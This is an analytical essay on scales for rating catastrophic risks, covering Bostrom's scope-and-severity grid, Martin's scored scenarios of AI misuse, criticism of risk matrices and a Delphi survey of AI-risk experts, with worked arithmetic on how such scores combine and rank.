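# Rating the Severity of Catastrophic Scenarios: Nuclear War, Pandemics and Totalitarian Rule on One Scale

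## What a severity rating measures

A severity rating is a score for how bad an event would be if it happened. People who study global risks rate imagined disasters, such as nuclear wars, pandemics, worldwide dictatorships and failures of artificial intelligence (AI), to compare outcomes that have little else in common. Some ratings are numbers. Samuel Martin's report on AI misuse for the Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, rates each scenario from 1 to 10. Other ratings are categories, such as "catastrophic" and "existential".

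On many scales, the top level stands for outcomes from which humanity never recovers. A rater could therefore give less than the highest score even to a nuclear war that killed billions of people, matching the worst published scientific projections for present arsenals, because survivors might rebuild. The lower score need not mean that the rater thinks the war unlikely or the deaths a small matter. On these scales, the score depends heavily on whether survivors would rebuild, which has to be judged from evidence about climate, food and institutions.

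### Severity, probability and expected harm

A severity rating leaves out probability. Risk analysts more often combine the two by multiplying them, which gives the expected harm. If an event has several possible outcomes, the analyst multiplies the harm of each by its probability and adds up the results. Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the general definition of risk as the product of probability and magnitude, but describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability".

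Two invented scenarios show how far severity and expected harm can come apart. Suppose that an epidemic has a 1 in 10 chance of happening this century and would kill 10 million people. Suppose also that some other disaster has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening and would kill everyone, taking the world's population as 8 billion. The expected deaths are the same:

- epidemic: 1/10 × 10 million = 1 million
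- extinction: 1/8,000 × 8 billion = 1 million

The second disaster would still kill 800 times as many people as the first. A planner who cares only about expected deaths this century would value preventing either one equally, but the two disasters would have very different severity ratings.

A rating also depends on which outcome the rater has in mind. "Nuclear war" covers anything from a regional exchange to the use of every warhead. Suppose a nuclear war would have a 90% chance of killing 50 million people, a 9% chance of killing 1 billion and a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The most likely toll is 50 million, the average is 215 million (45 + 90 + 80) and the highest is 8 billion. A rater could defend any of these as the severity of nuclear war, so two raters who agree on every fact may give different scores because they picked different figures. Raters can avoid this problem if the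 scenario specifies the outcome, such as "a war after which civilization collapses and does not recover". The chance that a war would end that way is then part of the scenario's probability, and the rater should not count it again in the severity score.

Probability here means a degree of belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers supply much of the field's vocabulary, takes it as the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, adds a complication that matters most for rare disasters: the analysis behind a low estimate may itself be wrong. If A is the analysis and X the disaster, then

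P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of X at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis has a crucial flaw, in which case the chance of X would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of X, which is about a thousand times the original estimate and accounts for nearly all of the risk. This uncertainty doesn't change how bad X would be, so it is a reason to widen the range for probability but not to change the severity score.

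### Global catastrophe, collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe does enormous harm worldwide, but the harm need not be permanent. Authors disagree about how much harm is required. In their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave two examples. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. An influenza pandemic would qualify if it caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, as would any other disaster on that scale. This leaves a thousandfold gap between the two examples. Baum treats the upper figure as the threshold, and later writers have tended to do the same.

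Others set the threshold as a share of the population. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts 10 million deaths with the 10% of the global population used by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that funds work on global risks. Atkinson (1999) set the threshold at 25%. Today 10% would be more than 800 million people and 25% more than 2 billion, so the strictest of these thresholds is about 200 times the loosest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) refers to "several million fatalities" or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Baum and Barrett, the founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, start from "significant harm to global human civilization" and give no number at that point.

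A severity threshold depends on what it counts as well as on its number. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of humanity, and count the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example, with 50 to 100 million deaths. That was between 3% and 6% of a world population of roughly 1.8 billion. The pandemic therefore meets a threshold of 10 million deaths and one of 10% of humanity affected, but not one of 10% killed. Authors also differ on whether catastrophic risks include existential ones. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, whereas Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that allow eventual recovery.

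Collapse is the loss of industry, trade and large-scale government over most of the world, with some people surviving. Recovery is the survivors' return to something like the earlier level of population, technology and institutions. Because a collapse may or may not be permanent, Bostrom lists *unrecovered* collapse as a separate outcome, in which humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. He also considers a cycle of repeated collapse, which would require a cause strong enough to bring down civilization each time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to return after every rebuilding, however much people had learned. He thinks that the longer such a cycle would have to continue, the less probable it is.

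Extinction here means the death of all humans. Bostrom uses "humanity" more broadly, to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under his definition, descendants who had changed beyond the biological limits of *Homo sapiens* would still count as humanity, and their replacing us would not necessarily be a disaster.

The broadest of these terms is existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the possibility of one. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the idea, defining an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper adds that the extinction must be *premature* and that the potential must be for *desirable* development. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a wording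 that Chin adopts.

Extinction is thus one kind of existential catastrophe among several. Bostrom names three more:

- permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach the highest level of technology that is feasible (unrecovered collapse belongs here)
- flawed realization, in which they reach it in a way that wastes most of what was possible and that nobody can later put right
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start goes permanently wrong

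Bostrom points out that factual criteria are enough to identify extinction and stagnation, while the last two categories require a judgment about what is valuable. A rater who puts an outcome at the top of the scale because it is "existential" may therefore be reporting a moral view as well as a forecast. Usage outside Bostrom's papers is looser. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues surveyed the literature from a starting set of 3,437 documents. They describe the common meaning of existential risk as extinction or anything judged to be of similar magnitude, with "a long-lasting global dictatorship" as one example. A regime that lasted three hundred years could fit that description but would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires permanence.

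### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The best-known way of arranging these outcomes is a grid that Bostrom drew in 2002 and enlarged in 2013. The later version has two axes, scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk: one person, a region or group, the whole world, many generations ("trans-generational"), or all or almost all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity is how badly the event affects the people within that scope. It can be imperceptible, endurable (significant harm that does not ruin life completely), or crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life). Bostrom's "severity" is therefore narrower than the severity that most rating scales report, because a score for a whole outcome covers both of his axes.

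His examples fall into the cells as follows.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One species of beetle lost | Global dark age | Existential catastrophe |
| Trans-generational | One Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
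| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A nuclear war that killed billions would be crushing in severity and global in scope, or trans-generational if the damage lasted long enough. It would belong in the top right-hand cell only if the loss extended to all or nearly all later generations. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have had consequences persistent enough to count as existential. He wrote that an exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, although it could be terminal for the cities hit.

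The 2002 version of the grid had only two levels of harm, "endurable" and "terminal". A harm to humanity as a whole was endurable if humanity could recover from it, so Bostrom put a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, in that category. In the 2013 grid a short-lived global tyranny is "crushing", because the column now describes what happens to the people who live under it, and permanence has largely moved to the other axis. Someone who compares ratings from the two versions could mistake this change in the scale for a change of mind about tyranny.

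Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objected to this mixing of space and time in an intermediate version of the grid from 2008, and the objection applies to the later version too. Personal, local and global describe how many people an event affects at one moment, while the generational levels describe how long the effects last. The grid has no cell for a harmful mutation that starts in one person and is passed on to descendants indefinitely. Torres also argued that "imperceptible" is only a mild form of "endurable", and proposed three separate measures: how many people are affected at a time, for how long, and whether they survive. The mixing of space and time is the more serious problem for rating catastrophes, because a brief war and an endless dictatorship differ mainly in duration, and a scale that combines duration with the number of victims makes that difference harder to see.

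*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that historical violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious, and that the same event may be terminal for a persecuted group. But he also described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The critics are right to object to more than his tone here, because the grid does rank a genocide below an existential catastrophe. That ranking cannot show that the victims of the genocide suffered less than anyone else.

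### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. If a rater scores three disasters 3, 6 and 9 on an ordinal scale, readers can conclude that the third is the worst, but not that it is three times as bad as the first or that the two gaps in severity are equal. Scores of 3, 6 and 900 would convey the same information.

Multiplying a severity score by a probability gives a "risk score" that is not an expected harm and can rank scenarios in the wrong order. For example, on a scale where 5 stands for 10 million deaths and 10 for the death of all 8 billion people, one scenario might score 5 with a probability of 20%, and another 10 with a probability of 8%. Their risk scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so the first appears to deserve more attention. Multiplying deaths by probability gives the expected harm, which is 2 million deaths for the first scenario and 640 million for the second, so the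 ranking reverses.

Multiplication of this kind needs a scale with a true zero and equal units, such as a count of deaths. A scale with known but unequal steps also works if the scores are converted first. If a score of *s* stands for 10^*s* deaths, then two separate disasters that each score 6 kill 2 million people in total, which is a score of about 6.3, not 12. But conversion requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for a dictatorship that kills few people but never ends. Bostrom accepts that a rater must first choose a standard of evaluation. For his own calculations, he assumes that lives have positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that it makes no difference when a life is lived.

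Without those assumptions, his grid is ordinal on both axes and ranks only some pairs of cells. Other things being equal, risks become more serious towards the upper right, so a genocide is worse than a recession in one country. The grid does not rank a genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, because the genocide is more severe and the thinning is wider in scope. A scale from 1 to 10 has to rank such pairs or declare them equal, so anyone who rates them on it is deciding, explicitly or not, how much scope is worth how much severity.

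### Two meanings of "worst case"

Part of the puzzle about nuclear war is that "worst case" can mean two things. A worst-case *projection* is the most harmful result in the published models of one kind of event, such as a war fought with present arsenals, and new research can raise or lower it. The worst case *overall* is the top of the severity scale, whatever the cause. A war can be as harmful as the worst-case projection without reaching the top of the scale, just as the strongest earthquake a fault can produce need not be the strongest earthquake possible.

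The top of the scale is also unsettled. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that both axes of his grid could be extended, though he does not pursue either extension. Scope could become "cosmic" if a disaster also destroyed the capacity of the reachable universe to produce intelligent life, and severity could become "hellish", since on some theories of value there are conditions much worse than death. Grey and Segerie do list risks of the second kind, known as s-risks, in which the future contains suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far, and they treat them as a special class of existential risk. If extinction already has the maximum score, such a future can only tie with it. A rater who thinks such a future is worse than extinction has to score extinction below 10.

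## A ten-point scale applied to AI scenarios

Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, tells thirteen stories in which people cause a disaster with AI, and scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and separately for severity. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned mainly with risks of extreme suffering, published the report. "Transformative" AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. "Misuse" here means harm that results from human decisions about such AI, as opposed to a takeover by AI systems acting against their operators. The harm need not be intended; the Center's later summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), counts reckless deployment as misuse alongside deliberate attacks.

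### Where the scenarios and scores come from

The scenarios are based on a survey of AI researchers. Martin dates the survey to 2019, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports that it took place in August 2020. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems taking control, and the other two were war and misuse.

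Going by medians, respondents assigned about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" together, and 20% to "other" alone. The median respondent rated their confidence in these estimates at 2 out of 7. Martin set out to describe the scenarios in that neglected 40%, drawing partly on what respondents had written under "other", where several had described automated infrastructure becoming fragile, or values and institutions slowly eroding.

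The survey supplied ideas for scenarios, but the scores are Martin's own. He says they rest on initial intuition and judgement, without rigorous evidence or analysis, and are meant to help decide which scenarios deserve more research.

The plausibility scores also depend on a baseline world ten to twenty years ahead, in which firms and governments use AI for almost everything, regulation lags, the leading powers own vast arsenals of autonomous weapons, and most observers expect superintelligent AI within a decade. Martin assumes that progress is gradual enough for human organizations to remain the main actors for years, and that AI systems follow their operators' wishes well enough for misuse to be a bigger worry than disobedience. All thirteen scores deserve less weight if either assumption is in doubt. They also reflect the technology available when he was writing, when, by his account,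 the AI tools that companies had deployed showed little agency of their own.

The plausibility scores are not percentages divided by ten. The highest is 7, for "Misaligned Metrics", and Martin warns there that continuing existing trends does not by itself make a scenario more than 50% likely.

Martin sorts the scenarios by how they end. If humanity dies out through weapons used in an AI-driven war, the scenario belongs under war. If AI-made weapons kill people in some other setting, or if AI without weapons makes civilization dangerously fragile, it belongs under decay. In other scenarios, people survive under a permanent social order that curtails their potential. He calls these totalitarian if the order looks horrible, and "non-anthropocentric disasters" if it does not. Examples of the latter include continued animal suffering, conscious AI systems that suffer, and the lock-in of tolerable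 values that nobody can improve. He places this category outside the scope of the report and enters question marks for both ratings, since its severity depends on whose suffering counts and how much.

| Category | Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Misaligned Metrics | Society comes to depend on unreliable AI from many competing firms | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | Monolithic Monopoly | One AI company becomes too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
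| Decay | Cascading Collapse | A computer virus brings down a highly automated world economy | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Heaven on Earth | Addictive AI media and companions replace ordinary life | 3 | 4 |
| Decay | Hell on Earth | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| Decay | 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Totalitarianism | 2084 | China conquers the world with AI-driven weapons | 2 | 6 |
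| Totalitarianism | Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and persuasion | 3 | 5 |
| Totalitarianism | Freedom in Security | Democracies make an emergency surveillance state permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or political power | 6 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company with an obedient superintelligence takes over the world | 3 | 4 |
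| War | The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| War | Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm leads to nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |

"Monolithic Monopoly" also appears in the report as "Unchallengeable Monopoly". None of the 26 scores is a 1 or a 10. For severity, this is easy to explain because Martin reserves 10 for certain existential catastrophe. It also fits people's tendency to avoid the extreme values of any scale, which Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

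### The decay scenarios

Decay covers crises that weaken civilization without a single decisive war or takeover. In "Misaligned Metrics", no AI company can keep its lead because competitors quickly copy or leak every new model. Many firms rush faulty products to market. Trading systems lose money, medical systems misdiagnose patients, and welfare offices and courts pursue badly chosen targets. People keep using the products because they are cheap and usually work. Propaganda multiplies, politicians cannot agree on what the risks are, and riots break out. Martin rates the severity at only 2 because nothing in the scenario kills as many people as a major conventional war. He thinks mild forms are very likely, but that large-scale harm would occur only if governments and the public mounted almost no coherent response.

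"Monolithic Monopoly" describes the opposite market, in which a single company, "AdvanTech", keeps its technology secret, buys or stifles its rivals, and uses lobbying and AI persuasion tools to block regulation. Many of the same small disasters follow, and the company covers them up. The severity score is one point higher than in the free-for-all, where a government could still step in, because a well-resourced company now opposes any attempt to make AI safe. Martin finds natural monopolies in AI plausible. He is less sure that a leading company would become so corrupt, since most firms seek favorable rules without building their business on a harmful product.

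In "Cascading Collapse", hackers working for a rogue state release a virus that rewrites its own code. They target another country's financial system, but the same software and chips run nearly everywhere, so the failures spread worldwide within hours. Within days, tens of millions of people lose access to their savings and medical records. Operators have no backup and cannot diagnose the fault, and the effects last for decades. The scenario's plausibility score is 4 because an economy able to automate itself this thoroughly might also have made its systems more robust than today's.

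In "Heaven on Earth", companies tune AI entertainment and simulated companions to hold attention, until many people prefer them to the effort of real life. Children grow up with developmental disorders, families retreat into separate echo chambers, and governments don't act until much of the economy depends on the products. Martin describes this as a change of values that people would have rejected beforehand, even if they approve of it afterwards. The scenario scores 3 for plausibility because it requires weak regulation, unusually powerful addictive technology and little cultural resistance.

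The other two decay scenarios score far higher for severity. "Hell on Earth" does so because it could lead to vast suffering, and "21st Century Visigoths" because the weapons would threaten every later attempt to rebuild. Martin remarks that the mass terrorism in "Visigoths" has much in common with war.

### Magnitude and chance in one number

Martin defines the second score as "severity/chance of existential catastrophe if it does occur", with 10 for certainty. Elsewhere he describes it only as how likely the scenario is to cause an existential catastrophe. Severity and the chance of existential catastrophe are different quantities. A disaster that was certain to kill 100 million people, but also certain to be followed by full recovery, would deserve a substantial score for severity and the lowest possible score for its chance of being existential.

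Martin rates "Cascading Collapse" a 4 out of 10. He thinks that millions could die, compares the damage to that of a major non-nuclear war, and calls human extinction very unlikely. A 4 is reasonable as a measure of harm. If the scale measured the chance of existential catastrophe in equal steps up to certainty, a 4 would mean about 40%, which is not very unlikely. He does not say that the steps are equal, so a 4 might mean 1%, but then readers can't tell what chance a 7 or an 8 stands for.

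"Heaven on Earth" also scores a 4, but for almost the opposite reason. It kills few people directly, and it could be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but Martin considers permanence unlikely because nobody would be enforcing it. The 4 therefore reflects a very large but unlikely loss, whereas in "Cascading Collapse" it reflects a moderate loss that the story makes quite likely. Three more scenarios score a 4, including a world in which most people have no work or political power. Readers can't infer from the score how many people would die or how long the damage would last.

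The score of 8 for "Visigoths" is hard to interpret as a probability. Martin's closing summary groups the scenario with "Cascading Collapse" as one that could kill on the scale of a major war but seems unlikely to lead to existential catastrophe by itself. If 10 means "certain" and the steps are roughly equal, an 8 cannot mean "unlikely". As a measure of harm, the 8 is defensible, since the story includes a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity. "Hell on Earth" is also hard to place on the scale, because some of its outcomes would be worse than extinction.

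The score also reflects a third quantity, how much a scenario acts as a risk factor for other disasters. "Monolithic Monopoly" scores higher than "Misaligned Metrics" mainly because it would make other disasters, such as the release of misaligned AI, harder to prevent. Martin says the damage from "Misaligned Metrics" depends on how plausible those other disasters are, but he does not say how much of their harm the score should include, and a rater who included all of it could justify almost any number.

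Mixing likelihood into a severity rating can also count the same doubt twice. Martin doubts that the democracies in "Freedom in Security" would slide all the way into totalitarian rule, and his doubt lowers both of the scenario's scores.

The same confusion probably explains why Martin's scores don't match his verbal ratings of whole categories. He calls the severity of totalitarianism "moderate/high" and that of decay "moderate/low", yet the median severity score is 4 in both. His verbal rating of totalitarianism applies if a truly stable global regime emerges, while the scores for individual scenarios allow for regimes that are milder or do not last. He also calls the plausibility of decay "high" and that of war "moderate", although the two middle scores for decay are 4 and 5, the same as the two scores for war.

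Separate entries would remove most of these problems. The entries for "Cascading Collapse" might be "deaths: possibly millions" and "chance of existential catastrophe: very low", both of which are already in Martin's text. However, the table would be longer and would no longer rank the scenarios in a single order.

### Multiplying the scores

Martin looks for scenarios that score high on both plausibility and severity, rather than multiplying the two scores. He also keeps watching those that score high on only one, because a likely but mild scenario may be a risk factor and an unlikely but terrible one may catch people unprepared. Since many readers will be tempted to multiply the scores anyway, the calculation below does so, but only as an illustration.

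Take three scenarios:

- "21st Century Visigoths": 5 × 8 = 40
- "Let Them Eat Cake": 6 × 4 = 24
- "Hell on Earth": 2 × 8 = 16

On these figures, mass unemployment under a wealthy elite deserves more attention than the permanent spread of ideologies that glorify suffering. That result depends on treating an 8 as exactly twice as bad as a 4. Suppose instead that each severity point stands for ten times as much harm as the one below it, so that the weight of a scenario is plausibility × 10^severity:

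- "21st Century Visigoths": 5 × 10^8 = 500 million
- "Hell on Earth": 2 × 10^8 = 200 million
- "Let Them Eat Cake": 6 × 10^4 = 60,000

"Hell on Earth" now outweighs "Let Them Eat Cake" more than 3,000 times over. The whole list changes as follows.

| Scenario | Plausibility × severity | Rank | Rank with tenfold severity steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21st Century Visigoths | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| The 60 Second War | 36 | 2 | 1 |
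| Catalytic Conflict | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | 24 | 4 | 7 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| Cascading Collapse | 16 | 6= | 8 |
| Hell on Earth | 16 | 6= | 3 |
| Silent Strings | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Misaligned Metrics | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Heaven on Earth | 12 | 10= | 9= |
| 2084 | 12 | 10= | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | 12 | 10= | 9= |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | 12 | 10= | 9= |

A step smaller than tenfold can also change the order. If each severity point multiplies the harm by *b*, "Hell on Earth" overtakes "Let Them Eat Cake" when 2*b*^8 is greater than 6*b*^4, or once *b* exceeds the fourth root of 3, about 1.32. "The 60 Second War" overtakes "Visigoths" once *b* exceeds 1.25. Above 3.5, plausibility only breaks ties, because the highest plausibility score in the table is 3.5 times the lowest. The tenfold ranking therefore follows the order of the severity scores.

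Plausibility might also rise by equal factors instead of equal amounts. If one point on either scale stood for the same factor, the scores should be added, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them. Krisper describes a standard method for road vehicles that adds roughly logarithmic ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. Adding gives "Let Them Eat Cake" and "Hell on Earth" the same score, 10. This pair of scenarios has now come out in three different orders, and Martin's definitions don't settle which is right.

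Small changes in judgement matter just as much. If Martin had given "Hell on Earth" a plausibility of 3 instead of 2, its product would have risen from 16 to 24, level with "Let Them Eat Cake". A single point makes a large relative difference at the low end of the scale, where going from 2 to 3 is a 50% increase, and scores based on intuition could easily be wrong by one point.

### The dispute over risk matrices

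Engineers and managers have argued about scores like these for years, mostly when discussing the risk matrix. This is a grid with probability categories along one side and severity categories along the other, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Searching for scenarios that score high on both criteria means looking in one corner of the grid. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes a widespread belief that the ranking in a matrix reflects an underlying quantitative ranking.

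Cox (2008) disputed that belief in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can put risks of very different size in the same category, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. This objection applies to "Cascading Collapse" and "Heaven on Earth", where the consequences range from a bad decade to a permanent loss.

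Krisper gives a simple example of how multiplying scores can reverse a ranking. On his four-level scales, a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week scores higher than a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months, although the plane loses far more oil in a year. He points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", and that replacing them with numbers does not make multiplying them any more meaningful.

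He also criticizes a ten-point severity scale that engineers have long used to analyse how products fail. It runs from annoyances, through the loss of secondary and then primary functions, to safety failures, so it ranks four kinds of effect as if they were amounts of one thing. Martin's scale has the same weakness, because it ranks social unrest, mass death and permanent loss of potential together.

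Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to decisions worse than random ones, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse risks tend to be rarer. In an invented example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each scale at 0.5, and the two figures add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with figures of 0.4 and 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, and its expected harm is 0.14. A risk with figures of 0.6 and 0.15 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its expected harm is only 0.09. Every risk rated medium in this example has less expected harm than every risk rated low.

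Martin's scores lean in that direction. The rank correlation between plausibility and severity across the thirteen scenarios is about −0.4, and he comments that most decay scenarios are more likely but less damaging. This is a reason for caution with the middle of the list, but it does not prove that the list is worse than chance, because the correlation is moderate, the list is short, and Cox's result is about real frequencies and severities, which nobody knows here.

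#### The case for a rough first sorting

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics but make more modest claims for the tool. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a way to screen risks and help decide which to treat first. Talbot (2018), writing as a practitioner, values the discussion that a matrix provokes, sometimes more than the rating itself, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading results. In a reply to critics, he argues that Cox's findings hold mainly within the scope of Cox's study, and that a poorly defined matrix considered apart from its inputs does not represent how people use one. This reply is fair for a workshop where the participants know what each number stands for, but it is less convincing when readers find the scores in a published table.

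Krisper would replace matrices with quantitative methods, in which raters give ranges or probability distributions in real units. These methods are clearly better for oil leaks. For a war or an ideology that has no precedent, the distribution would be a guess, although a wide range would at least show how uncertain the rater was. Krisper admits that with either approach, years may pass before anyone can check an assessment against events. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry offer a middle course for assessing the likelihood of malicious AI use, replacing unaided intuition with a structured assessment.

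Ordinal scores are enough to rank some scenarios without any arithmetic. If one scenario scores at least as high as another on both plausibility and severity, and higher on one of them, it should rank higher under any sensible way of combining the two. Martin's thirteen scenarios form 78 pairs. This rule ranks one scenario above the other in 33 pairs, and the scores are identical in 3. The order of the other 42 depends on how plausibility is weighed against severity. All of this assumes that each score is right and has the same meaning throughout, which "Cascading Collapse" and "Heaven on Earth" give reason to doubt.

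By the same test, no scenario beats "Misaligned Metrics", "Let Them Eat Cake", "21st Century Visigoths" or "The 60 Second War" on both criteria, so one of these four must come first whatever the weights. Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall and that "Visigoths" may be comparable. "The 60 Second War", "Catalytic Conflict" and "Visigoths" take the first three places whether one multiplies the scores, adds them, or treats each severity point as a doubling of harm. "Hell on Earth" displaces "Catalytic Conflict" from third place only if each severity point multiplies harm by more than 2.5. The scores therefore give a fairly stable first sorting of which scenarios to examine.

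The scores are a weaker guide to which scenarios can be left out. Requiring at least 5 on both criteria would keep "Visigoths" and "Catalytic Conflict" but drop "The 60 Second War", which has the highest severity score but a plausibility score of 4. It would also drop "Hell on Earth", whose outcomes could be worse than extinction. Martin guards against this by watching scenarios that score high on only one criterion, which works if users of the table keep the two scores separate.

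## Scales built on deaths, money, probability and permanence

Some researchers tie their scales to something more definite than a single intuitive score, such as deaths, dollars, the probability of extinction or the difficulty of stopping the harm. Three test events show how well these designs separate disasters: a pandemic that kills 15 million people, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion, and the extinction of all 8 billion. The war kills more than 300 times as many people as the pandemic, but extinction kills only 1.6 times as many as the war. A scale that counts only deaths will therefore put the war much closer to extinction than to the pandemic.

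### One top level for every catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for one such study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and experts rated only those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and organizations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

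The rubric describes each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
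| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

All three test events belong in level 5, the rubric's highest, although the death toll is 15 times the level's threshold for the pandemic, 5,000 times for the war and 8,000 times for extinction. The rubric makes finer distinctions at lower levels, separating injuries from a few deaths and a few deaths from hundreds. That suits a survey about the next five years in which many of the risks, such as fraud or loss of privacy, mostly do harm well below level 5.

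Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of level 5 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The mean weights each level's number by its probability, which treats the five levels as equally spaced and can hide the worst outcomes. An expert who puts 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4 has a mean of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe (level 5). Another who puts 10, 10, 25, 30 and 25 points on levels 1 to 5 has the same mean but sees a 25% chance of catastrophe. The chance of reaching level 5 is therefore more useful for comparing catastrophic risks.

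The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks a 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more.

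These percentages are hard to interpret because an outcome can reach level 5 through any of the ten areas. A 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm might mean a 12% chance of continental devastation, or it might mostly reflect the chance of losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The study also compares its figures with those from forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference probably comes from the tournaments' death threshold, which is 800 times as high. Some may come from the choice of people. Domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and those who volunteer for a survey on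 AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

The 18 risks' probabilities also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe as if the risks were independent, because they overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between companies could make both more likely. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The experts did not estimate the combined probability.

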